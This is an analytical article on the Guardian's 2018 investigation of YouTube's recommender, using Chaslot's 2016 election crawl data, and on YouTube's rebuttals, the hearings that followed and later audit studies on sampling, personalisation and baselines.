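# YouTube's response to the Guardian's 2018 investigation of its recommendation algorithm

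## What did Chaslot and the Guardian report, and how was the data gathered?

In February 2018 the Guardian published an investigation by its journalist Paul Lewis into YouTube's recommender, the software that chooses which videos the site suggests. Lewis used data that Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer at YouTube and its parent company Google, had gathered before the November 2016 US presidential election. The Guardian found that, among the most recommended videos that took a side, about six favoured Donald Trump for every one that favoured Hillary Clinton. YouTube rejected the investigation's method and conclusions. In 2019 it announced that it would recommend less "borderline content", its term for videos that come close to breaking its rules.

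YouTube recommends videos on a viewer's homepage and in the "Up next" list beside the video being watched. When autoplay is on, the next video comes from that list. YouTube says in *On YouTube's recommendation system* that recommendations lead to more viewing than either search or channel subscriptions. In WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop*, Chaslot put viewing from recommendations at 700 million hours a day.

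### Chaslot and AlgoTransparency

Chaslot wrote a doctoral thesis on the game of Go and began working on YouTube's recommendations in 2010, according to KQED's *Ex-Employee Says YouTube's Algorithm Favors Conspiracy Theory Videos*. In WIRED, he dated that work to 2010 and 2011 and said one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on YouTube. MIT Technology Review reports that he worked at Google from 2010 to 2013, including some time on display advertising. His inside knowledge of the recommender was therefore about five years old when he collected the election data, so his case is better judged by the data than by his recollections.

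Google fired Chaslot in 2013, citing his job performance, a reason he disputes, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci reported in the New York Times (Tufekci (2018), in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*). Chaslot told KQED that he had wanted to build algorithms that would lead people out of filter bubbles, that his manager advised against it, and that he was fired shortly after he went ahead anyway. He described one prototype to MIT Technology Review. As a person scrolled, it widened their search results from the Ford Focus to cars in general, and then to other things they had once looked up, such as ice skating. When the magazine asked about his account of the firing, neither Google nor YouTube addressed it. The two versions could both be true, since an engineer who pursues a project against a manager's advice may well get a poor review for it, and neither version affects the counts.

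Chaslot later co-founded AlgoTransparency, a project that publishes data on what YouTube recommends. According to its home page, its mission is to expose the impact of the most influential algorithms, starting with YouTube. YouTube shows how often people have viewed or liked a video but not how often the site has recommended it. AlgoTransparency tries to fill that gap for a set of topics including elections, mass shootings and science. Chaslot chose the topics and search terms himself, so the data can show where recommendations lead on subjects he already suspected were a problem, but not how common such problems are across YouTube.

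The project's election studies of 2016 and 2017 started from a search. By 2019, the project was instead looking for the videos that YouTube recommended from the largest number of different channels, as The Next Web's *'YouTube recommendations are toxic,' says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019) describes.

### How the recommender chose videos

In its early years the recommender treated a click as a sign that the viewer wanted the video. YouTube found in 2011 that this was a poor guide. In the company's example, a tennis fan wants to see highlights from Wimbledon, but clicks on one promising thumbnail after another and gets people in their bedrooms talking about the match. In 2012 YouTube added watch time, the total time viewers spend watching, to the recommender, and views immediately fell 20%.

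By the time of the election, the system worked in two stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016), a computing conference paper, describes both. The first stage, candidate generation, narrows YouTube's entire stock to hundreds of videos that may be relevant to the viewer, according to lecture slides of the same title (del Río, 2016). The second stage ranks those candidates. It predicts expected watch time using weighted logistic regression, according to a blog summary of the paper, also called *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016).

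The technique works like this. Every showing of a suggestion is one training example. A suggestion that the viewer ignores has a weight of one, and a suggestion that the viewer clicks has a weight equal to the time he or she then spends watching. Suppose YouTube shows a video *N* times and *k* viewers click on it, watching for *T*₁, *T*₂, … *T*ₖ minutes. The model then learns odds of

(*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₖ) / (*N* − *k*).

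Most suggestions get no click, so *N* − *k* is close to *N*, and the odds are close to the average minutes watched per showing. In a made-up example, YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. Twenty people click on the first and watch for five minutes each, so its odds are 100/980, or about 0.10. Forty people click on the second and watch for one minute each, so its odds are 40/960, or about 0.04, and it ranks lower despite getting twice as many clicks.

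This calculation favours whatever people choose and then keep watching, regardless of its politics or accuracy. Chaslot told KQED that conspiracy videos do well on such a measure because a viewer who thinks everybody else is lying will spend all their time on YouTube. The engineers' paper confirms the measure but doesn't establish whether conspiracy videos scored higher on it.

The algorithm also used inputs other than watch time. Katzowitz reports in *Did YouTube's recommended videos swing the election for Trump?* that YouTube told the Guardian it had begun to give more weight to viewers' "satisfaction" in 2016. YouTube measures this partly through surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five counts as what YouTube calls "valued watchtime". Since few people answer the surveys, a second model predicts everyone else's answers.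 YouTube also uses shares, likes and dislikes. It gives no fixed formula for combining these signals, and it made the change in the same year as Chaslot's election data, so outsiders cannot tell how far his results reflect watch time alone.

### What the crawler did

Having left the company, Chaslot could study the recommender only by sampling its output. He wrote a crawler, a program that opens videos, records what YouTube recommends beside them, and follows those recommendations in turn. The search term or video from which a crawler starts is its seed. In outline the procedure ran as follows:

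1. Search YouTube for a candidate's name, with no viewing history.
2. Open a video from the top of the search results.
3. Record the videos at the head of the "Up next" list.
4. Open one or more of those and record what YouTube recommends beside them.
5. Repeat to a set depth, run the whole thing again many times, and count how often each video has come up.

AlgoTransparency told visitors how to try a small version by hand. They would search for a candidate and then click on the first recommended video six times in a row. The project's program did the same many times and averaged the results. The team also published its code so others could vary the search term and the depth.

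The empty history matters because YouTube personalises its recommendations using what a viewer has watched before and other signals. A crawler with somebody's history would partly measure that person's taste. Without one, it records what YouTube recommends to a new viewer who starts with a search term and follows every suggestion.

What the crawler collects depends heavily on how many suggestions it follows from each video. Chaslot's published code, which appears under the user name pnbt as *Exploring YouTube recommendations*, lets the operator set this number and the number of search results to start from. It can also start from the most viewed videos on a subject instead of YouTube's ordinary search results, and it finishes by printing the 50 videos that came up most often. Following only the first suggestion six times yields a single chain of six videos. Following three suggestions from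 every video, six steps deep, yields up to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092 recommendations from one starting point. Many will be repeats, which the method is designed to find, because a video that recurs on separate branches is one that YouTube recommends from many places.

Chaslot's team used the three-suggestion version for the 2017 French presidential election and described it in a post that MediaShift republished. From 27 March they ran the script every day for each of the eleven candidates. They then took the 1,542 most recommended videos up to 10 April and ranked the candidates by how often their surnames appeared in the titles. Three names made up nearly 60% of the mentions: Jean-Luc Mélenchon of the far left, Marine Le Pen of the National Front, and François Asselineau, who wanted France to leave the European Union and was polling below 1%. The same three ranked highest when the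 script started from any of the other candidates.

Counting surnames in titles is a crude measure, since a video attacking Le Pen and a video praising her each count as one mention. Asselineau's place is hard to explain by his popularity with voters, though a small group of supporters who uploaded and watched many videos might account for it. The French result also doesn't fit a simple right-wing bias in the recommender, because the left-wing Mélenchon was among the three. The team asked whether metrics such as watch time might promote the most populist candidates, but did not answer the question.

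They also noticed that for some candidates on some days, half of the most recommended videos later disappeared from YouTube, mostly because YouTube or the uploaders had closed the accounts. A crawl records one moment, so nobody can check this kind of work by repeating the crawl on the same material.

### The results for the 2016 election

Chaslot published his US election result a few weeks after the vote. The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022) quotes his central claim that "more than 80% of recommended videos were favorable to Trump", whether the crawler had searched for "Trump" or "Clinton". He had collected the data on several days before the election, according to CleanTechnica's *Don't Be Evil*.

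Strikingly, the recommendations tilted against Clinton whether the starting search was for her name or Trump's, so the tilt did not come merely from searching for Trump. A search for Clinton could lead to videos against her because her opponents made videos about her too.

The Guardian's investigation went back to Chaslot's data with fresh eyes. By 2018 the database was generally described as holding about 8,000 videos, the number that came up when British MPs questioned YouTube about the investigation within a week of its publication (CleanTechnica writes of more than 6,000). That was too many for the journalists to watch. They took 1,000 of the most recommended, went through them one by one, and judged whether each was likely to have benefited Trump or Clinton. Katzowitz reproduces the outcome:

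| Judgement | Videos | Share of all 1,000 | Share of the 643 partisan videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to benefit Trump | 551 | 55.1% | 85.7% |
| Likely to benefit Clinton | 92 | 9.2% | 14.3% |
| Neutral, even-handed or unrelated to the election | 357 | 35.7% | – |

The most widely repeated figure, "six times", comes from dividing 551 by 92, which gives 5.99. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) records Christian Matheson, one of the MPs, putting it to YouTube that the site had been six times more likely to recommend videos that aided Trump's campaign. The count does not fully support that wording, because it includes each video only once, and the chance of being shown a video also depends on how often YouTube recommended it. The ratio also leaves out the third of the sample that took no side. The journalists chose the 1,000 videos in the sample because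 YouTube had recommended them most, so the proportions may not hold for the other 7,000 or so.

"Likely to benefit Trump" is also a broad criterion. A video could meet it without praising or even mentioning Trump if it damaged Clinton enough. Chaslot counted dozens of videos containing conspiracy theories about her, including claims that she had suffered a mental breakdown or had Parkinson's disease.

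The Guardian's 86% is close to Chaslot's "more than 80%", but both figures come from recommendations that Chaslot's own program collected. The journalists checked his labelling, which makes it unlikely that he had simply sorted the videos to suit his argument. They did not independently measure YouTube's recommendations, so any fault in how the program gathered the videos would affect both figures.

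The crawler counted recommendations that YouTube showed to a program. It could not count the recommendations that YouTube showed to people, or how many people accepted them. Katzowitz notes that viewers had watched the election videos in the database more than 3 billion times before the vote. That total includes views from every source, not only recommendations but also searches, subscriptions and links on other sites, and one person can account for many of them. Chaslot gave MIT Technology Review an example of how little a view count reveals. A video with 2.5 million views might have needed 50 million recommendations to get them, or YouTube might have recommended it 500,000 times and viewers then shared it with one another.

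Katzowitz nevertheless thought it was apparent from the 3 billion views, together with what Twitter and Facebook had disclosed about propaganda and fake news, that Trump had "benefitted from tainted algorithms". Chaslot's database can't show this for YouTube because it contains no data on voters. Showing it would require knowing how many American voters saw these videos because of a recommendation, and how many of them voted differently or stayed home as a result.

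## How did YouTube answer, and what was said in reply?

YouTube rejected the investigation in a statement to the Guardian, which Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, later reprinted. The company made these points:

- It strongly disagreed with "the methodology, data and, most importantly, the conclusions" of the research.
- The 8,000 videos did not give an accurate picture of what YouTube had recommended before the election.
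- Search results and recommendations reflect what people search for, how many videos exist and which ones people choose to watch. That was "a reflection of viewer interest" and not a bias towards any candidate.
- The Guardian was trying to "shoehorn" its findings into a common story about technology's role in the election.

YouTube did not identify a specific fault in the method or give figures of its own. Its response was also somewhat inconsistent, because it explained a tilt that might not have existed if, as it claimed, the 8,000 videos misrepresented what it had recommended.

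The explanation is compatible with much of what Chaslot believed. He objected to a system that optimises for watch time, and such a system can favour a candidate without any engineer intending it. If one candidate's supporters upload more videos and watch them for longer, the recommendations will probably favour that candidate.

The following month, Tufekci answered YouTube's argument that its recommendations reflected viewers' interests, in a New York Times essay that Ingram quotes in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps loading people's plates with sugary, fatty food until their tastes adjust. When the health department complains, the managers reply that they are only serving what people want. If she is right, earlier recommendations partly shape viewers' choices, so YouTube cannot cite those choices as an independent cause. Her own evidence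 was slight, an informal experiment that *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism* (Morris, 2018) calls unscientific. The analogy explains how a feedback loop could arise but does not show that one did in 2016.

YouTube soon changed its tone. After it emerged that the Senate intelligence committee had written to Google asking how it protected the recommender from "malign incursion", YouTube asked the Guardian to update YouTube's statement. In the new version, YouTube said that in 2017 it had changed its algorithms to rank authoritative sources higher in search results, and had added a "Breaking News" shelf to the homepage and a "Top News" shelf to searches. It also said that it did not recommend videos with inflammatory religious or supremacist content, even when they did not clearly break its rules, and thanked the Guardian for its "work to shine a spotlight on this challenging issue".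 The news measures came after the election and mostly concerned search and the homepage, so they had no bearing on whether the Guardian had described the 2016 recommendations correctly.

### Senator Warner and foreign manipulation

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, asked the question about "malign incursion" in writing after a hearing on social media and the 2016 election. Google replied in *Responses to Questions for the Record for Mr. Kent Walker* that its systems detect attempts to inflate view counts, subscriber numbers and other measures that feed into recommendations. It added that viewers can turn off autoplay with one click and delete their watch history. This answer covers cheating but not misleading videos that the recommender promotes because real people watch them.

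According to The Hill's *Top Senate Intel Dem warns of YouTube manipulation by foreign intelligence groups*, Warner told the Guardian on the Monday after publication that recommendation algorithms like YouTube's are "intrinsically flawed" even at their best, because they favour "outrageous, salacious, and often fraudulent content". He also warned that foreign intelligence services and other bad actors could manipulate them.

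Fox News reported that Graphika, a firm that tracks political disinformation campaigns, had also analysed the 8,000 videos. Graphika concluded that networks of fake Twitter accounts and bots appeared to have pushed many of them. It said pro-Trump digital consultants controlled the networks, with "a presumably unsolicited assist" from Russia. YouTube told Fox News that it had seen no evidence of manipulation by foreign actors, and that less than 5% of all its views came from outside sources such as social networks and search engines.

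That 5% is an average across the whole site, including music and comedy, and the figure for a set of election videos could have been very different. Outside links can also matter without supplying most of a video's views. If they bring in the early viewers, the recommender may treat that viewing as a sign of interest and offer the video to many more people. Graphika's work on Twitter doesn't establish that this happened, and only YouTube had the records to check.

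Warner returned to the subject at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on 5 September 2018. Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook and Jack Dorsey of Twitter appeared, according to *Warner Social Media Hearing Opening Statement* (Warner, 2018). Google had offered to send its lawyer Kent Walker, but the committee declined, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Warner Slams Google for Not Sending Representative to Senate Intel Hearing*. Warner said he was "deeply disappointed" that no top Google executive had come, and named YouTube among the products the senators wanted to ask about.

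### The Commons hearing

Juniper Downs, YouTube's global head of public policy, answered questions from British MPs on 8 February 2018, six days after the Guardian published its investigation. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee was sitting in Washington for its inquiry into fake news. Its chair, Damian Collins, began by asking about the role of recommendations in supplying fake information. Downs said that the recommender worked well for YouTube's main uses, such as comedy, music and education. She said that news made up less than 2% of watch time, but conceded that "we still have work to do" in that area.

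Even 2% of YouTube's viewing would be 20 million hours a day, based on Fox News's figure of a billion hours for the whole site. Later in the hearing, Downs said that YouTube did not count people's opinions about current events and politics as news. If the 2% excluded such opinion videos, it may have excluded much of what Chaslot had collected.

Rebecca Pow, one of the MPs, said the Guardian had found that "Up next" was the largest source of traffic for false news channels. Downs replied that she was not there to comment on the newspaper's methodology, and that recommendations were "largely a reflection of user interest". When Pow pressed her, she said the research dated from before the election and YouTube had made a lot of progress since, though some results were "not where we want to be as a product". She gave an example of news ranking going wrong. When share prices fell earlier that week,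 the algorithms recognised "stock market plunge" as a news search because established outlets were using the word "plunge", but they did not recognise "stock market crash" until somebody pointed it out.

Christian Matheson then put the six-to-one figure to Downs. She again began to decline to comment, and he told her to comment. She said that YouTube disagreed with the method. Asked why, she answered, "We were not provided the 8,000 videos to examine them", and began to add that Chaslot was a former employee. Matheson interrupted to say that YouTube had "the whole set" and could run the Guardian's method on that. Downs did not take up the suggestion.

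YouTube had already told the Guardian that the sample was inaccurate, though not having seen the videos would have been a fair reason to reserve judgement on how the journalists had labelled them. Even without seeing the list, YouTube could have objected to how Chaslot's program collected recommendations, but Downs did not. Matheson's proposal did not depend on the list either. If YouTube had kept its records, it could have picked out the election videos it recommended most often in the autumn of 2016 and had people sort them as the journalists had.

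Downs instead said that if the recommender had suggested more content about one candidate, she thought it was because users had shown more interest in that candidate and searched for him or her more. She said broadcasters had also given one candidate more coverage.

Downs's argument would explain a surplus of videos *about* Trump, but the Guardian's journalists had counted which candidate each video was likely to *help*, so a popular attack on Trump would have counted for Clinton. Chaslot had also found the tilt toward Trump when his program started by searching for Clinton. Viewer interest could still explain much of the tilt if Trump's supporters watched more political video than Clinton's did, but Downs offered no evidence about that.

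Matheson suggested that the recommender might simply reinforce what had gone before. Downs replied that YouTube built no political bias into its algorithms. She said people tended to leave the site when it offered them the opposite of what interested them.

She gave a more hopeful account when another MP, Giles Watling, suggested that sensational misinformation must be good for business. She said YouTube had trained its algorithms to demote clickbait, meaning videos with titles in capitals or salacious thumbnails. The company expected to lose watch time, and at first it did. But watch time later recovered and then rose, she said, because people began to watch the better videos that replaced the clickbait.

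Downs gave no dates or figures for this, so outsiders can't check it. If it is true, it is evidence against the idea that sensational videos are always the best way to increase watch time, at least over a longer period. It also weakens YouTube's defence that recommendations reflect viewers' interests, because viewers' choices followed when the company changed what it recommended, so the recommendations had partly shaped those interests. At a conference in 2019, a Google spokesperson similarly said that company studies found people engaged more with quality content. Google would not tell The Next Web whether borderline content was more engaging on YouTube.

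The MPs could also cite that morning's front-page Wall Street Journal report that YouTube's recommendations often led to divisive, misleading or false videos. Johanna Wright, who ran product management for recommendations, had told the Journal "this is our responsibility". Downs said of the results in the article that "frankly we are not proud of them". Julian Knight asked whether she accepted the Journal's methodology while disputing the Guardian's. She answered that the results pictured in the Journal had come from YouTube. As Morris notes, a former YouTube engineer had helped the Journal too, so such help evidently does not explain why Downs treated the two reports differently.

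There is a reasonable distinction between the Journal's examples and the Guardian's ratio, although Downs did not spell it out. YouTube can hardly deny a picture of its own page, but a picture doesn't show how often such recommendations occur, and the Guardian's ratio was a claim about frequency. By accepting the Journal's examples, Downs conceded that the recommender sometimes promoted bad material, but not that it had favoured Trump's side six to one.

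### The RT video and the Mueller report

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less borderline content. Chaslot called this "a great victory", according to Tubefilter's *Former Algorithm Engineer Guillaume Chaslot Calls YouTube's Decision To Stop Recommending Conspiracy* (2019). Three months later he and the company were arguing again, over the report by Robert Mueller, the special counsel who had investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election.

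By then AlgoTransparency was checking more than 1,000 channels a day. Chaslot found that the analysis of the Mueller report YouTube recommended from the most channels in the week after its release was a video from RT, the Russian government-funded broadcaster. Daring Fireball's *YouTube Gamed Into Recommending Russian Propaganda on Mueller Report* (2019) quotes him as saying that YouTube had recommended it "more than half a million times from more than 236 different channels". EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project on Russian disinformation, cited the Washington Post's lower total of over 400,000 recommendations, compared with about 64,000 views. The 236 channels included those of major news companies, fringe websites and commentators from across the political spectrum.

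The number of channels is the more reliable figure. Neither total can be a count of recommendations that real viewers received. Chaslot told The Next Web that other videos about the report had more recommendations in total than RT's did. He was struck that so many channels led to a video with so few views, and that the recommendations stopped after two days. He did not claim to know why.

YouTube disputed the finding. In a statement quoted in The Mac Observer's *YouTube Recommended Russian Site to Analyze Mueller Report*, it said that the tool "does not accurately reflect how YouTube's recommendations work", or how people use the site. It told The Next Web that, "as with most assertions made by AlgoTransparency", it had been unable to reproduce the results, but did not describe how it had tried. A crawl repeated after the two days were over would have missed the video, but YouTube could have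 used its own records to establish how often it had offered the video to viewers.

Chaslot replied that he would love to know of any discrepancies, and that the best way to find them was for Google to share which videos YouTube recommends. He also mentioned a Google engineer's talk about correcting biases in YouTube that included, as an example, a video AlgoTransparency had flagged earlier. A single match is weak support for his method, but his request for data was reasonable. In May 2019, Google's director of information policy told Canadian parliamentarians that the company "continue[d] to try to improve" the transparency of YouTube's recommendations (openparliament.ca, 2019). When Quartz later asked whether YouTube would publish how many times it recommends each video, the company did not respond.

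Senator Harris had made a similar request to Google, asking it to give at least five independent non-profit organisations the data they needed to study false and hyperpartisan content. In its written answers to the Senate, Google listed its existing partnerships but did not commit to providing the data. Harris also asked for copies of any studies Google had done on how false content performed, and it mentioned none.

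### Replies to other researchers

At the end of 2019, Mozilla published a timeline of 14 replies that YouTube had given to outside research and reporting over 22 months, and later extended it to 22 replies. Mozilla was campaigning for YouTube to release data, and Chaslot held a Mozilla fellowship at the time. The timeline groups the replies under mocking headings such as "You're doing it wrong", so the quotations are a better guide to what YouTube said than the headings.

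In August 2019 researchers in Switzerland and Brazil published a study of how YouTube viewers move towards radical channels. YouTube said it strongly disagreed with "the methodology, data and, most importantly, the conclusions", the same words it had used in response to the Guardian. This time it added a specific objection, that the study did not reflect recent changes to YouTube's hate speech policy and recommendations.

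In other cases YouTube cited evidence that it would not release. When the New York Times reported in 2019 on the recommender's part in the rise of the far right in Brazil, YouTube challenged the researchers' methodology and said that its internal data contradicted their findings. It declined to provide the data, or even statistics that could be used to test the findings, according to CJR's *The YouTube 'radicalization engine' debate continues* (2020). For another Times article, YouTube officials said that in internal tests, people who watched one extreme video were, on average, recommended more moderate ones, but they would not share those tests either. The company may well have been right in both cases, but readers could not check its claims against the evidence it cited.

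Mozilla's description of all of the first 14 replies as "evasive or dismissive" is too sweeping. YouTube confirmed the Times's findings about false medical claims on the Zika virus in Brazil, called the results unintended and said it would change how its search tool surfaced such videos. As with the Wall Street Journal, YouTube conceded problems with particular results but resisted claims about the recommender as a whole.

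YouTube's description of its system also changed. Downs had told the MPs that watch time was "obviously an important metric for us". According to Sky News, YouTube said in June 2019 that it no longer used watch time as a metric at all, although it later described "valued watchtime" as one of the recommender's signals.

YouTube gave its most detailed criticism of Chaslot's work in October 2019, twenty months after the Guardian's investigation. Quartz had used AlgoTransparency's data to report that YouTube was heavily recommending a Chinese propaganda video about the Hong Kong protests. In a series of tweets, YouTube called Chaslot a "former Google ads engineer", leaving out his work on recommendations, and raised these objections:

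- Most recommendations are personalised, while AlgoTransparency collects its own in a browser's incognito mode.
- The project counts every recommended video equally, including those far down the list, as if one person could choose them all at once.
- The channels from which it starts do not represent YouTube as a whole.
- YouTube could not reproduce the result.

To support this, the company cited one figure, which compared views rather than recommendations: a Vox video about the protests had ten times as many views as the Chinese one.

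## Were YouTube's objections to the method justified?

In February 2018 YouTube rejected the Guardian's result on the grounds that the videos were not an accurate sample of what it had recommended and that its recommendations reflected what viewers wanted. It added a third objection, about personalisation, in October 2019, during the dispute over the Hong Kong video. Outside researchers, not YouTube, spelled out what may be the most serious problem, which is that a six-to-one ratio means little without a baseline. Most of the evidence on these points dates from 2019 or later, after YouTube had changed the recommender. It can show how well a method like Chaslot's tends to work, but it can't reproduce YouTube's 2016 recommendations.

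### Sampling

Chaslot's crawler started from searches for "Trump" and "Clinton" on several days before the vote. YouTube is surely right that the results can't represent its recommendations as a whole, since most people on the site that autumn had not just searched for a candidate.

The search terms a crawler starts from can greatly change its results. In *Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition*, Alfano, Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues ran a modified version of Chaslot's crawler in August and September 2019, using five search terms for each of six topics. The crawler followed five suggestions from every video and collected 3,905 videos per search, including repeats. Three people then rated the 100 most recommended videos in each topic. Of the rated videos still online, 47.5% contained a mild or severe conspiracy theory when the crawler started from "gurus" such as Jordan Peterson and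 Ben Shapiro, compared with 3% when it started from tiny houses.

So it would be a bad mistake to generalise from Chaslot's seeds to all of YouTube. But the Guardian's ratio was about the election, and the two candidates' names are about the most natural starting points for that subject. Both names produced the tilt. People also reached election videos from comedy clips, news channels and their own homepages, and those routes might have given a different ratio.

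The sample is less reassuring than its size suggests, because a crawler follows links and the videos it collects are not independent of one another. If one popular attack on Clinton leads to twenty more from the same few channels, all twenty can enter the count. The 1,000 videos that the journalists watched therefore don't have the same margin of error as a poll of 1,000 voters. Running the crawler many times, as Chaslot did, evens out the randomness in YouTube's suggestions, but it can't correct for the news on those days. A bad week for Clinton could have tilted the recommendations, and the results would then be weak evidence of what YouTube had recommended in July.

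In 2019 YouTube also complained that AlgoTransparency gave a suggestion far down the list the same weight as the top one. Alfano and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by ranking videos with PageRank, a measure Google's founders devised for web pages. It estimates how likely someone is to land on a video by following links at random, so a video that many paths lead to ranks higher. However, someone choosing at random picks the fifth suggestion as often as the first, and real viewers probably don't.

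The sampling objection is strong against any claim about everything YouTube recommended before the election, but much weaker against the claim that YouTube mostly offered pro-Trump videos to a new user who searched for either candidate at that time.

### Personalisation

YouTube later objected, correctly, that most viewers are not newcomers. Megan Brown, a researcher at New York University, made the same point to The Markup. She said that a bot without a history can reveal the recommender's "default settings", but that people don't encounter recommendations that way in daily life.

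YouTube's best support comes from a study of vaccine videos led by the University of Illinois and the United Nations. In *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines*, Ng, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2023) asked 113 people, 33 from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN system and 80 paid online workers, to start from a WHO video and find an anti-vaccine video in as few clicks as possible. For comparison, the researchers ran 40 crawls in browsers with no history and 40 through YouTube's API. In all, they collected 27,074 recommendations.

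Anti-vaccine videos stayed below 6% of recommendations at every step for both real people and clean browsers, but the other recommendations differed considerably. Among the WHO and UN participants, pro-vaccine videos rose from about 22.5% of recommendations to about 40%. In the clean browsers, they fell below 10%, while videos unrelated to vaccines rose to about 90%. The researchers concluded that a clean browser is not a valid replacement for real users.

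That conclusion is stronger than the design supports. The participants were looking for videos about vaccines and chose what to click, whereas the browsers took the top suggestion. A person who keeps clicking on vaccine videos will get more of them, with or without a personal history. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that their methods "are not entirely comparable".

A cleaner comparison gives a result more favourable to Chaslot. For *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023) recruited 99 people to install a browser extension for nine days, about two years after the 2020 election. Each day the extension opened YouTube in two windows, one signed in to the person's account and one incognito. In both, it played a seed video for two minutes, followed the "Up next" recommendation, and repeated this until it had a trail of five videos. Of the 45 seed videos,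 15 supported false claims about the 2020 election, 15 were neutral and 15 opposed such claims. The extension also ran 88 searches.

The search results barely differed between the signed-in and incognito windows, but the "Up next" trails differed a great deal. The researchers scored each trail from −1, if every video opposed election misinformation, to +1, if every video supported it. The scores did not differ significantly between the signed-in and incognito trails (*t* = −0.62, *p* = 0.53). Personalisation therefore changed which videos people got without detectably changing the average amount of misinformation. Chaslot's ratio also measured the mix of videos rather than particular titles, so the lack of a viewing history may have mattered less than YouTube suggested.

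This result deserves some caution for two reasons. Only 1,082 of the 6,943 videos in the signed-in trails concerned elections, and videos on other subjects score zero in either window, which makes a difference harder to detect. Opposite changes in different groups can also cancel out in an average. After neutral seeds, Republicans got more misinformation than Democrats.

The NYU study examined how much people's own politics changed the videos YouTube recommended to them. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes how Brown and her colleagues recruited 527 YouTube users in autumn 2020 and assigned each person one of 25 starting videos. Each person then followed a fixed rule for 20 steps, such as always clicking on the third recommendation. This kept the person's real history but removed their choice of videos. The researchers then estimated the politics of every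 recommended video with a model trained on what people share in political forums on Reddit.

Liberals and conservatives received slightly different recommendations, with a great deal of overlap. Fourteen people, about 3%, ended up in what the researchers defined as a rabbit hole, where the recommendations were both extreme and narrow. More surprisingly, everyone's recommendations drifted to the right, whatever their politics, and this drift was much larger than the gap between liberals and conservatives. Brown placed the end point of the drift at about the Wall Street Journal, which is hardly extreme.

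If 2016 was similar, a crawler without a watch history would have picked up the larger, shared part of the pattern and missed the smaller, personal part. But the NYU researchers measured left and right in 2020, not support for Trump or Clinton in 2016. Their volunteers, recruited through Facebook advertisements, also leaned young, educated and Democratic.

The personalisation objection also doesn't establish whether Chaslot's figure was too high or too low. YouTube probably recommended fewer pro-Trump videos to committed Clinton supporters than to his crawler, and more to committed Trump supporters. Later experiments with artificial histories suggest that personalisation can increase recommendations of extreme videos for some people. Tech Policy Press describes an audit in which the chance of far-right recommendations rose by 37% for bots with very right-wing histories as they kept watching.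 *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* also reports that YouTube promoted extreme videos after an account had interacted with far-right material.

The same objection applies to research that clears YouTube. In *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019), Ledwich and Zaitsev collected the recommendations shown to an anonymous account on videos from 816 political channels. They estimated how often viewers saw each recommendation by assuming that every view of a video displays ten of them. For example, if a video had 1,000 views and one of its ten recommendations pointed to Fox News, they would count 1,000 showings for Fox News. They then compared the number of showings each group of channels gave to the other groups with the number it received from them.

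Recommendations favoured mainstream outlets, including Fox News on the right, while conspiracy and white nationalist channels received almost none. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that the recommender steers people away from extremism. Quartz reported that the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan replied that the study was flawed from the start because its recommendations were not personalised. In *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, McCann rewrote the study's abstract to apply only to people new to YouTube.

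Ledwich and Zaitsev called anonymity their main limitation, but doubted that the recommender treats signed-in users very differently. Ledwich also pointed out to CJR that much of the research on the other side used anonymous data too. That is a fair reply, but the limitation weakens his conclusion more than Chaslot's. Ledwich set out to refute the theory that YouTube learns a person's tastes and recommends ever stronger versions of what they like, and an account that never watches anything can't test that. Chaslot's count of what YouTube offered on a given subject did not depend on such learning.

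### The missing baseline

Even if YouTube had accepted the Guardian's ratio in full, whether the recommender had amplified pro-Trump videos would still depend on the baseline, the mix of videos to which the recommendations are compared. YouTube came close to making this point in its first statement, when it mentioned how many videos exist and which ones people choose.

The calculation is simple. Divide the ratio among recommended videos by the ratio in the baseline:

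amplification = recommended ratio ÷ baseline ratio

Recommendations ran 6 to 1 for Trump, which could reflect amplification or none, depending on the ratio among the partisan videos that people watched. Nobody outside YouTube knows that baseline, so the two used here are hypothetical. If the baseline was 4 to 1 for Trump, amplification was 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times. If it was 6 to 1, amplification was 6 ÷ 6 = 1, which means there was none.

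What people watched is a flawed baseline, however, because recommendations produce much of that watching. YouTube said in 2018 that the recommender drove about 70% of watch time, according to Alfano and colleagues. In the hypothetical 4 to 1 case, 80% of partisan viewing favoured Trump. If 70% of partisan viewing came from recommendations, and people accepted them in the proportion offered, 6 in 7 for Trump, then recommended pro-Trump videos made up 0.7 × 6/7 = 60% of all partisan viewing. The remaining 20% must have come from the 30% of viewing that people found themselves, so that viewing favoured Trump 2 to 1. Compared with that ratio, the recommender amplified pro-Trump videos by a factor of 3, not 1.5.

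A click on a recommendation doesn't prove that the recommendation caused the viewing, so counting clicks may overstate the critics' case. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives an example from Amazon. A shopper looking for winter gloves clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Similarly, some people who clicked on a recommended video about Clinton's emails would have looked for one themselves.

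Another possible baseline is all the videos available on the subject. If Trump's supporters had uploaded six times as many videos as Clinton's, a recommender choosing at random would have produced the Guardian's ratio. The NYU researchers could not tell whether their own result arose because the recommender favored conservative videos or because YouTube's library leaned conservative to begin with. Alfano and colleagues similarly conceded in a footnote that they had shown that YouTube recommended conspiracy theories, but not that it did so more than some neutral system would.

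No baseline is neutral in every sense. Recommendations that matched the mix of videos in YouTube's library would favour whichever side uploaded most, and recommendations that matched viewing would favour whichever side watched most. Brown asked critics of such systems "compared to what", since ordering videos by date or keyword also favours some videos over others.

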